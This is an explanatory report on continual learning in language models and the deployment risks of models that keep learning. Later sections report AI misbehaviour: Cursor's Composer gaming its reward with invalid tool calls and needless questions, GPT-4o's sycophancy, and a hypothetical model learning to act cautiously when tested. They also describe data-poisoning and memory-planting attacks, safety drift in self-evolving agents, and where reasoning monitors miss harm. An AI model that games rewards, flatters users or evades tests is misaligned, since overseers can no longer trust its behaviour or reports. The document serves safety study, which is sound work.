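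A further experiment comes closer to an agent stuck on a difficult bug. The researchers took nine problems, each of which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. One system simply kept trying. Another kept the feedback from earlier attempts in its context window, dropping the oldest when it filled up. The third used SDPO to update the model's weights after every 16 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, the first system found a solution in 41.5% of runs, the second in 35.6%, and the SDPO system in 53.2%. The SDPO system also solved one problem that neither of the others ever did.

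At first, the teacher produced no correct solutions to most of these problems, even with feedback from a failed attempt in its context. It could still recognise which parts of an attempt looked wrong, and many small corrections eventually added up to a solution. But the experiment measured only whether the model solved the current problem, not whether updating its weights to fix one bug might make an agent worse at fixing the next.

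SDPO depends on how well the model understands feedback. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, it did worse than GRPO. Misleading feedback can train the model to do the wrong thing, just as it put bad entries into ACE's playbook. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it used the student's latest weights directly, training eventually broke down, and the best score was 36.1%, compared with about 50% for teachers that changed gradually.

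### A model that writes its own study material

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a model rewrites new material before training on it, much as people often learn more from rewriting their notes than from rereading the textbook. The model reads a passage and writes a *self-edit*, usually a list of things that follow from the passage. If the passage says that version 4 of a library breaks the date parser, the self-edit might add that projects that parse dates should stay on version 3. The model then trains on the self-edit and answers questions without seeing the passage.

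SEAL also trains the model to write better self-edits. For each passage, the model writes five, and a separate copy of the model learns from each. The self-edit whose copy answers the questions best becomes an example of good study material. After two rounds of this with 50 passages each, Zweiger and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on new passages:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers after one passage | After 200 passages together |
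|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own untrained self-edits | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and material from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, which agrees with the 9% that Shenfeld and colleagues got from further pretraining. The small model also learned to write study material at least as good as GPT-4.1's. But it still got more than half of the questions wrong, even though it could understand the passages when it had them to read. A note that the model could read would work much better for facts like these.

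SEAL does not solve forgetting, as the model's scores on earlier passages gradually fell when it learned from new ones. The method is also slow because judging each self-edit requires training a model on it and testing the result, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. At that rate, testing the 250 self-edits in one round one at a time would take two to three hours. Every passage in the training rounds also needs questions with known answers, which the agent's daily work does not supply. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write the questions itself.

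SEAL lets a model choose its training data and settings, but the procedure that updates the weights is fixed, as *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues and Fan and colleagues reported small experiments in which models edited weights directly, though some of the sessions failed.

### Updating a few memory slots

The methods so far improve the lesson but usually let it change any weight in the network. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) limit the changes to parameters that the model seldom uses for its other knowledge. A *memory layer*, which holds a pool of a million slots, replaces one of the model's ordinary layers. Each slot has a key and a value, as in attention, but both are trained parameters. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys match best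 and combines their values, so it uses only a tiny part of the pool.

Updating every slot that a new fact uses would still cause forgetting, because some of those slots help with grammar or other general knowledge. The method therefore looks for slots that this fact uses a lot and ordinary text rarely uses. It scores each slot i with a formula from document search:

score = (share of the new text's lookups that go to slot i) × ln((N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1))

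N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and nᵢ is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose two slots each receive 1% of the new text's lookups. If 900 of the ordinary batches use the first slot and nine use the second, the first scores 0.001 and the second scores 0.046, about 44 times as much. The method updates the 500 slots with the highest scores and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

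Lin and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion weights, which learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. They measured forgetting with a different set of trivia questions. The model's score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a popular technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the score fell by only 11%, and the model learned at least as many of the new facts.

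Part of the difference came from using a simpler optimizer for the sparse method. The simpler optimizer also reduced forgetting in the other two methods, but it reduced how much they learned. When all three used the same optimizer, the sparse method still caused the least forgetting.

This method suits trivia facts well because few other things depend on them. Lin and colleagues found that a typical fact involves only about 100 to 500 slots. A better way to debug, by contrast, should affect the agent's work on many kinds of code, so it may need the slots that ordinary text uses often, which the method avoids. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only facts, for which looking things up already works, and say the next step is to try harder tasks such as programming.

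The method also needs a model with a memory layer, which most models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) partly removes this obstacle by adding memory layers to pretrained models. It again found much less forgetting than with full fine-tuning, but its way of choosing slots affected how much the model learned and retained.

### A trained cache for one body of text

Cartridges, small trained caches from Hazy Research, avoid damaging the model because training them leaves its weights unchanged. A cartridge has the same form as an ordinary KV cache but far fewer entries, and training sets its values directly.

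To train a cartridge, Hazy Research has the model read a short section of the text, ask a question about it and answer. The training algorithm then adjusts the cartridge until the model gives nearly the same token probabilities with the cartridge as it did with the section in view. This is also self-distillation, but with a document in place of the example and a cache in place of the student's weights. Hazy Research uses this method because the more obvious one, training the cartridge by having the model predict the text itself, produced cartridges that could recite a document almost perfectly but were bad at answering other questions about it.

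Across several tests on long documents, cartridges matched the results of reading the full text with 38.6 times less memory. For Llama 3 70B, the same saving would shrink the cache for a full 128,000-token context window from 42 gigabytes to about 1.1. The method also works on documents too long for the model's context window. An 8-billion-weight Llama model translated from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using a cartridge that held a 484,000-token textbook on the language.

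The cartridge barely affected the model's knowledge outside the document. As the cartridge grew to about a gigabyte, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 54.7% to 54.3%. With LoRA weights of similar size instead, it fell to 45.3%. Any loss disappears when the harness removes the cartridge. In this respect a cartridge is more like a note than a change to the model's weights, although it is trained by gradient descent and people can't read it.

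Training time makes cartridges awkward for knowledge that changes. A person can correct a line in a notes file in seconds, while training a cartridge for an 8-billion-weight model took about half an hour on eight H100 chips. A team could train one overnight for a large codebase that many agents use, but it would have to store each day's changes elsewhere until the next night. Hazy Research found that two cartridges can be used together without further training, so the team might put recent changes in a small separate cartridge.

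### Learning while reading

*Test-time training* changes the weights during use, as the model reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, give a model an attention window of only 8,000 tokens. To make use of anything earlier, it has to store what it read in its weights. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes one training step on them:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the prediction loss on the latest 1,000 tokens)

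W stands for the weights that can change and η for the step size. A text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates, one for every 1,000 tokens. The updates need no reward, examples or feedback, because the next token of the text is always the right answer.

An ordinary model gains little from such updates because nothing in its training prepared it for them. Tandon and colleagues therefore train the starting weights, W₀, to make the updates more useful. During training, the model updates itself as it reads a text, and the algorithm then adjusts W₀ so that these updates would have led to better predictions. In a small demonstration, the updates hardly helped a model without this preparation, but a model with it nearly matched full attention. This result fits Khurram Javed's view that developers would have to train a model from scratch to learn how to learn.

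The design also guards against forgetting by updating only the last quarter of the network's blocks and giving each of those blocks a second, frozen layer to hold knowledge from pretraining. In models with 3 billion weights, the method predicted text at least as well as full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. At that length it ran 2.7 times faster because it did not search through a growing cache.

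The model keeps these updates only until the text ends. Each new text starts from W₀, so an agent would start on a second bug without the updates from the first. Keeping the updates between texts would be a different experiment, because training prepared W₀ for one text at a time, not for months of accumulated changes. Tandon and colleagues describe the method as compression, which keeps the important information and discards many details. That works for the general structure of a codebase, but the agent could lose an exact test command that it read 100,000 tokens ago.

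### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (2025) describes a network as a set of learning problems inside one another, each with its own rate of updating. Its Hope model replaces the usual split between short-term and long-term memory with a series of blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. The paper reports that Hope improves continual learning and the use of long contexts.

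The two-weight network, which forgot task A when it trained on task B alone, suggests why slow updates could help. A slow block that updates only after training has covered both tasks, using their average error, gets the benefit of mixed training without storing old data for years. But the interval between updates must cover both tasks, so a block that updates once a day gets no such benefit if the agent works on tablib in January and tenacity in February.

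*Nested Learning* also argues that forgetting is a natural consequence of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room. Richard Sutton is more hopeful and calls forgetting "totally curable". The compression argument is surely right for a full network, but the two-weight network had room for both tasks and still forgot one, so a lack of capacity cannot fully explain forgetting.

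*Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), a paper from Google, proposes a separate sleep phase for moving a fast block's contents into slower ones. The model quickly picks up temporary information from new input while awake. During sleep, it moves recent information into parameters that change more slowly, then rehearses on data it generates itself. The paper argues that this cycle should replace the usual division between training a model and using it. Unlike Anthropic's "dreaming", this sleep phase changes the weights.

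Rehearsing on generated data could help with one of the main difficulties of replay, which is that the developer has to keep the old data. But a model can rehearse only what it generates. If it rarely writes about an obscure part of chemistry, rehearsal will do little to protect that knowledge, and once the knowledge begins to fade, the model may generate mistakes and learn from them.

### New subjects and changing facts

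Each of these papers uses its own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Harrington and colleagues ran eight methods on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and separated cases where new subjects are added while the old ones stay the same from cases where the facts within a subject change.

For new subjects, the model learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology, with 500 examples of each. For changing facts, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 and collected facts that changed from one copy to the next. They tested the model on 50 changed facts at each stage, and on 50 facts that stayed the same throughout.

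Two of the methods, ACE and GEPA, do not change the weights. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The table omits the eighth method, ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

| Methods | New subjects | Changing facts |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA and ACE | Learned quickly, then lost much of it at the next subject | Learned the most changed facts, but got worse on unchanged ones |
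| Modified SDFT and SDPO | Ended above their starting scores in finance and biology | Learned little, and got worse on unchanged facts |
| GRPO | Ended below its starting score on at least one subject | Learned some changed facts and kept the unchanged ones |
| Cartridges and a form of test-time training | Stayed flat or declined | Changed little |

SDFT was the only one of the eight to finish with all three subjects at or above its starting scores. GEPA failed most dramatically. Its score on financial questions rose by almost 40% while it practised them, but it lost nearly all of that gain after practising biology. A system with frozen weights can therefore still forget if it keeps rewriting the same page of instructions. GEPA kept whatever helped with the current subject, and its scoring did not reward performance on the previous one.

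Harrington and colleagues tested modified versions of SDFT and SDPO. In the original SDFT, the teacher has an example in its context that the student lacks. In their version, the teacher is the model from the previous stage, which pulls the student back towards its old answers. That should help a model keep its skill with tools while it is trained on biology, but it should also make a changed fact harder to learn, since the teacher still gives the old answer. Their SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers instead of using a teacher that is given feedback. The comparison is good evidence about anchoring a model to an earlier version of itself, but it does not show that the original methods make new facts harder to learn. Shenfeld and colleagues' version of SDFT taught a model about the disasters of 2025 very well, though these facts did not contradict anything the model had already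 learned.

Some of the apparent damage to unchanged facts also came from how it was measured. With SDFT, the model's score on them fell from about 30% to 15%, which Harrington and colleagues call "catastrophic memorizing". But many of the supposed changes in Wikipedia were only matters of formatting, or had no clear right answer. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the damage disappeared. SDFT and supervised fine-tuning then neither taught the model the changed facts nor harmed its score on the others. GRPO and SDPO ended with scores of about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, a small improvement given how few test questions there were.

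GRPO did well on facts because the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong. In another test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Even a good prediction can easily turn out wrong, and GRPO got worse as it learned from the noise. SDFT seemed to do much better, reaching about 62% accuracy on future years. But only one future year remained by then, with 50 reports, so the margin of error is about 14 points either way and the result could be luck.

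No method handled both kinds of change, because they require opposite behaviour. A model learning biology should leave almost everything it knows about finance unchanged, while a model learning that a country has a new prime minister should at once overwrite the old belief and whatever depends on it. Keeping the model close to its earlier version helps with the first kind of change but hinders the second. An agent working in a codebase faces both kinds, for example when a project adds a new module and renames an old one in the same week.

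However, the weight-changing methods made only about 16 updates in each stage, so some may have failed to learn a fact because the training was so brief. Harrington and colleagues present the results as evidence about which situations call for which kind of update, not as a ranking.

They also tested chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depends on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B from zero to 40%. But Qwen3-8B learned from the successful work of larger models, so this was closer to ordinary training than to learning from its own experience.

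### After the hundredth update

All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that companies deploy, and most of them stopped after a few lessons:

| Work | Largest model | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| SDFT | 14 billion weights | Three skills, with a 7-billion-weight model |
| SDPO | 8 billion | 131 programming problems |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts |
| Cartridges | 8 billion | One text of 484,000 tokens |
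| Test-time training | 3 billion | One text of 128,000 tokens |
| Harrington and colleagues | 8 billion, for methods that change weights | Six years of company reports |

SDFT and SDPO both outperformed competing methods by more as model size increased, because larger models learn better from what is in their context and so make better teachers. If that trend continues, self-distillation should work well on the strongest models, though nobody has shown this publicly.

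Newer work has not moved much beyond this scale. *Harness-Model Collaboration for Long-Horizon Continual Learning* (October 2026) uses models with 8 and 14 billion weights. Its method stores strategies outside the model and also trains the model to carry them out. Over four stages of training on simulated science tasks, the smaller model's score rose from 38.1 to 60.5, while a model with the harness but no training averaged about 38. In a separate test, a model trained with this method learned science tasks, then household tasks, then online shopping, and its final science score was the same as after the first stage. These results suggest that notes and weight updates can help each other, at least over three or four stages.

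The length of the sequence is the greater worry, because small losses can add up. After SDPO trained a model on programming problems, the model's average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4, or about 2.5%. If every new task lowered the score by the same proportion, the model would lose about 7% after three tasks, which is easy to overlook, and 92% after a hundred. Losses may well level off before then. In the longest sequence of separate lessons, a model trained with sparse memory fine-tuning lost only 11% of its score on other trivia after 1,000 facts, but a fact is a much smaller lesson than a new skill.

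## Running a model that keeps learning from its users

A company that runs a learning model for many customers has to decide whose experience changes which weights. It can keep one model that learns from everyone or a separate set of weight changes for each customer. With separate changes, an agent could learn tablib's rules without applying them to anyone else's project, but each set adds to the cost of running the model.

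### One shared model or many separate ones

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If many users share the weights, the chip can read them once and produce the next token for everyone in the batch. Suppose a group of chips can read 14 terabytes a second. They can read Llama 3 70B's 140 gigabytes of weights 100 times a second, so 100 users who share those weights could each get up to 100 tokens a second. (This ignores the time needed for users' caches and for computation.) If every user had a separate copy, the chips would take a full second to read all 100 copies, so each user would get at most one token a second.

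*Low-rank adapters*, the small sets of added weights that LoRA trains, avoid most of this cost. A layer normally multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. With an adapter, it computes

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Every customer shares W, but each has their own A and B. Some matrices in Llama 3 70B are 8,192 by 8,192, or about 67 million numbers. For a matrix that size, an adapter of *rank* 16 has an A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns, and a B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns. That is 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers together, about 0.4% of the original. The chips can compute Wx for the whole batch and then add each customer's small correction.

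If adapters for the whole model took the same share, one customer's adapters would occupy about 550 megabytes. This small size limits what they can learn. The matrix A reduces the 8,192 input numbers to 16, and the correction can depend only on those 16. That may be enough to learn a project's conventions but too little for a large new skill.

Each adapter also learns from much less experience, because it is trained on only one customer's data. The developer has to test every adapter separately and retrain them all when it replaces the underlying model, because an adapter corrects one particular set of weights. A shared model avoids these problems and can use lessons from one project in others. But it spreads mistakes just as widely, and if two projects have opposite rules, it can follow both only when its context shows which project it is working on.

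### How Cursor trains on live use

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has come closest to running a shared model that learns from its users. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

The company began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. As Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains, Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on whether programmers accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing it is

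0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This method needs user responses to the current model, because responses to an older version no longer match what the model does. Cursor therefore releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing one and collecting the data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions.

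In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good.

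Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the training, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. A comparison between live users is better evidence than a benchmark, but the gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to hack the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

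Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done and will object. This is partly right, but Cursor caught Composer asking too many questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, so it did not need users to identify the problem. Objections also help only when users can recognise a bad answer.

### Frequent retraining or continual learning?

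Composer learns from its users through frequent retraining by Cursor, its developer. Between updates, its weights are as fixed as those of any other commercial model. A programmer who corrects a mistake may see it again an hour later, unless the correction is still in Composer's context or notes. In the formula from *Continual Learning Exam*, e is the pooled experience of many users, and n rises by one about every five hours.

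The practice still meets part of the definition of continual learning, because experience changes the weights and the tests before each release should catch large losses of earlier abilities. But an update takes billions of tokens, which is far from learning a rule from one comment. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress. Composer also learns what suits Cursor's users in general. If a tablib maintainer rejects a patch because it has no changelog entry, that rejection is a tiny part of one update, and most of the other feedback has nothing to do with changelogs.

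Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would come closer to learning a job. The company still uses simulated practice, and trained Composer 2.5, a later release, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2.

### Poisoned data

When users supply the training signal, anyone who can use the product can try to influence the model. Under Tab's simplified reward, training encourages a suggestion if programmers accept it more than 25% of the time and discourages it if they accept it less often. Suppose programmers have seen a suggestion with a security flaw 1,000 times and accepted it 100 times. An attacker could push its acceptance rate above 25% by using fake accounts to accept it 201 times. If the suggestion were for an obscure library, and programmers had seen it ten times and accepted it once, three fake acceptances would be enough. A real system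 is harder to fool, because the model also learns from similar suggestions and the company can filter out suspicious accounts, but attacks are still easier in rare situations, where few honest users supply data.

A model's safety training may be easier to attack than its programming ability. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety, and that ordinary harmless datasets can weaken it too. Ten examples would probably do much less harm when mixed with billions of tokens of other data. An adapter trained on one company's data has less other data to dilute them, although the damage would stay within that company.

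Attackers can also target an agent's notes. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites attacks that plant a lasting memory in an agent through a single tool call or a web page the agent reads.

### Private information and deletion

Training on users' sessions can also store their secrets in the weights. If a programmer's session includes a password and the model memorizes it, a shared model might later produce it for a stranger. A harness can restrict a notes file to one team, but it can't restrict access to individual facts stored in a network's weights. Training a separate adapter for each customer reduces the risk because other customers never use it, though it may still reveal data to employees of the same company who aren't allowed to see it.

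Deleting information from a model that has trained on it is difficult. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a company can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The company could return to a version saved before the model trained on the information and repeat the later updates without it. With an update every five hours, removing something from 30 days ago would mean repeating about 144 updates. The resulting model would still differ from one that had never trained on the information, because users in those 30 days were responding to versions that had already learned from it.

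With adapters, the company can delete everything it learned from a customer who leaves. But removing one employee's password from an adapter while keeping the rest is as hard as removing it from a shared model. Notes are easier to correct, but deleting one may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write a skill or another note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair skills and notes derived from a bad entry.

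### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Honest users can also make a model worse by rewarding answers that please them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge it instead of giving better answers.

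OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

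An invented example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one:

| Answer | Main reward | User's rating | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 40% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The preferred answer changes when the weight on ratings passes one third. Ratings may still improve the model on most other questions, so its average scores could go up while it gives worse advice to people with bad plans.

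OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The user trial was a weak check on the new reward because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users rate flattery highly, both the training and the trial will favour it.

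OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the behavior to the company's focus on short-term feedback and reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

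GPT-4o did not learn continually. OpenAI had released a handful of major updates to it since May 2024, so it knew which one to withdraw. If OpenAI had updated the model every five hours, it would have released about a dozen more updates between Friday and Monday, and the flattery might have grown too gradually for any one update to stand out. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and will test for sycophancy before releases.

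### Testing a model that keeps changing

OpenAI's tests at least examined the model it released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that safety testing generally depends on this. A developer trains a model, freezes it and gives it to evaluators, whose report applies to the released model because the weights are the same. If the weights then change with use, the report no longer describes the model people are using.

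The Oxford piece imagines a programming assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, most of them with good reason, so it learns to give in more often. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. These changes don't require an attacker. CodeBot could also forget its safety training as it learns, because the same weights hold that training and its skills. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that such losses add up when developers fine-tune a model on one field after another.

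A developer could test every update before release, as Cursor does, instead of relying on a single test. It would also need to limit the total change since the last full evaluation. Suppose each update may lower the rate at which the model refuses harmful requests by at most half a percentage point. After 30 days of updates every five hours, the rate could have fallen by 72 points without any update breaking the rule. Small changes are also hard to detect, because if a model refuses 95% of 400 harmful requests, the margin of error is about two points either way. A gradual decline is much easier to see when each version is compared with the one that evaluators approved.

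The Oxford piece proposes such limits, which it calls *drift bounds*, and a new evaluation whenever a model exceeds them. Measuring drift only on ordinary programming requests could miss large changes in how the model responds to dangerous ones. The piece also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned and continuous monitoring by regulators.

It also proposes keeping the parts of a model responsible for safety behaviour separate from the parts that learn. An adapter does not achieve this, because although it leaves the original weights intact, its correction can still change any answer, including a refusal. Another idea is to find the internal features that produce refusals and check after each update that they still work. This could reveal damage before it affects behaviour, but reliable tools for this do not exist yet.

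Frequent testing can distort the results. If test conversations become training data, the model may learn to pass the tests. A developer can avoid this by testing a separate copy and discarding the conversations. But if the developer releases only the updates that pass, it still selects for models that do well on those tests, so it should keep some tests in reserve.

The developer also needs to be able to undo an update, which means keeping earlier versions and knowing which of them was safe. Restoring an earlier version discards anything useful the model has learned since, but leaves in place any notes the model wrote in the meantime. If the developer then resumes training with the same faulty reward, the problem will probably return.

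### Measured drift in agents that learn

Experiments on *self-evolving agents*, which update their own weights, notes or tools, have found the kind of drift imagined in the Oxford piece. In one experiment from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), small Qwen models trained themselves on programming problems they had written. The researchers tested the models on harmful requests every ten updates, and safety declined gradually over 200 updates. Extra safety training at the end helped only slightly, raising one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%.

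Notes alone caused a larger drop in refusals, without any change to the model's weights. A programming agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and summarized the strategies it had found useful. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context.

Drift caused by notes can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of a customer service agent's work and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so it is uncertain how much less safe the agent became. The case resembles the GPT-4o update, except that a line in the agent's notes file changed rather than its weights.

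The programming agent's strategies also made its context longer, which might have weakened its attention to safety. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation. Their agents saved lessons from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests. In a control condition, the agents got longer standing instructions in place of the lessons, so the total length stayed the same. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

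| Model | No lessons | Lessons from harmless tasks | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the lessons therefore caused most of the change. Lessons from harmless tasks describe how to get things done and contain no examples of when to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that adding examples of refusals largely prevented the decline, but the agents then succeeded less often at harmless tasks.

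*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could revise their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise identical ones that could not. The self-revising assistants completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others. They also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, while the others never did. For example, one assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to.

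The gap of 43.9% to zero greatly overstates the usual risk, because Das and colleagues searched for tasks on which the learning assistant failed and the other one did not. Across all the candidate tasks they tried, the rates were 32% and 24%. Even those tasks came from a search for failures, so they don't show how often drift occurs in ordinary use. Neither do the 105 scenarios in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, which Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) refined to expose the problem. In those scenarios, a stored preference such as impatience or thrift led all eight models to choose worse tool settings where the preference did not apply.

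These results weaken the Oxford piece's distinction between memory and learning in the weights. Memory is easier to delete, but it can change an agent's behaviour enough to make an earlier safety test misleading. So evaluators need to test agents with realistic notes as well as empty ones.

Some safeguards are easy to add. When Shao and colleagues told the programming agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an assistant's reasoning before the assistant acts. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor did worst when the fault was inside a tool the assistant had written, because the assistant's reasoning could look harmless while the tool leaked data. A harness would have to test such tools separately,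 before the assistant saves them and again when it uses them for a different kind of task.

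## The dispute over how much the lack of continual learning limits AI

A company that lets a model's weights change during use risks poisoned data, leaked secrets and a gradual loss of safe behaviour. Whether those risks are worth taking depends on how much fixed weights limit the system. Researchers disagree widely about this, and they often have different kinds of work in mind, such as that of an employee who knows one office well or a scientist making a discovery.

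### Workers who get better at the job

Patel (2025) makes the economic case in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to do small jobs for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated them 5 out of 10, and they did not improve with practice, whereas his human editors improved by noticing small things about his tastes and his audience. In his view, raw intelligence matters less to people's usefulness, and they are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small efficiencies.

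Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes better instructions for the next one. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play Charlie Parker. He guesses that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had told him that companies could automate such jobs within five years by collecting data on each job, even if progress stalled.

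The comparison understates models' abilities in one respect, because every student in it is a beginner. A model is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band and gets the last player's notes. Those notes could teach her the band's habits quickly, but they would not help much if she had to switch to the violin. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for skills the model did not learn in training.

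Nobody can test his 25% figure directly, because progress did not stop. Models with fixed weights have since doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI and sped up Anthropic's work, so AI can have large effects without learning on the job, though this doesn't show that it can replace whole employees. None of the six models that Epoch AI tried in November 2026 met its standard for staff on any task, although that may reflect the models' poor judgement as much as their lack of experience.

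Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, agrees that learning on the job is valuable but thinks other weaknesses mattered more for most tasks. In software, agents at the time could not match people who had only three hours, which leaves little time for experience to build up. He also thinks models could learn roughly as people do, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning a lot from each case, but they are improving at both.

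Both men expect a dramatic change if models ever learn as efficiently as people. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes about 3 × 10²³ calculations, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. Patel adds that copies of a model could pool what they learned in different jobs, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world.

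### A world too big for any training set

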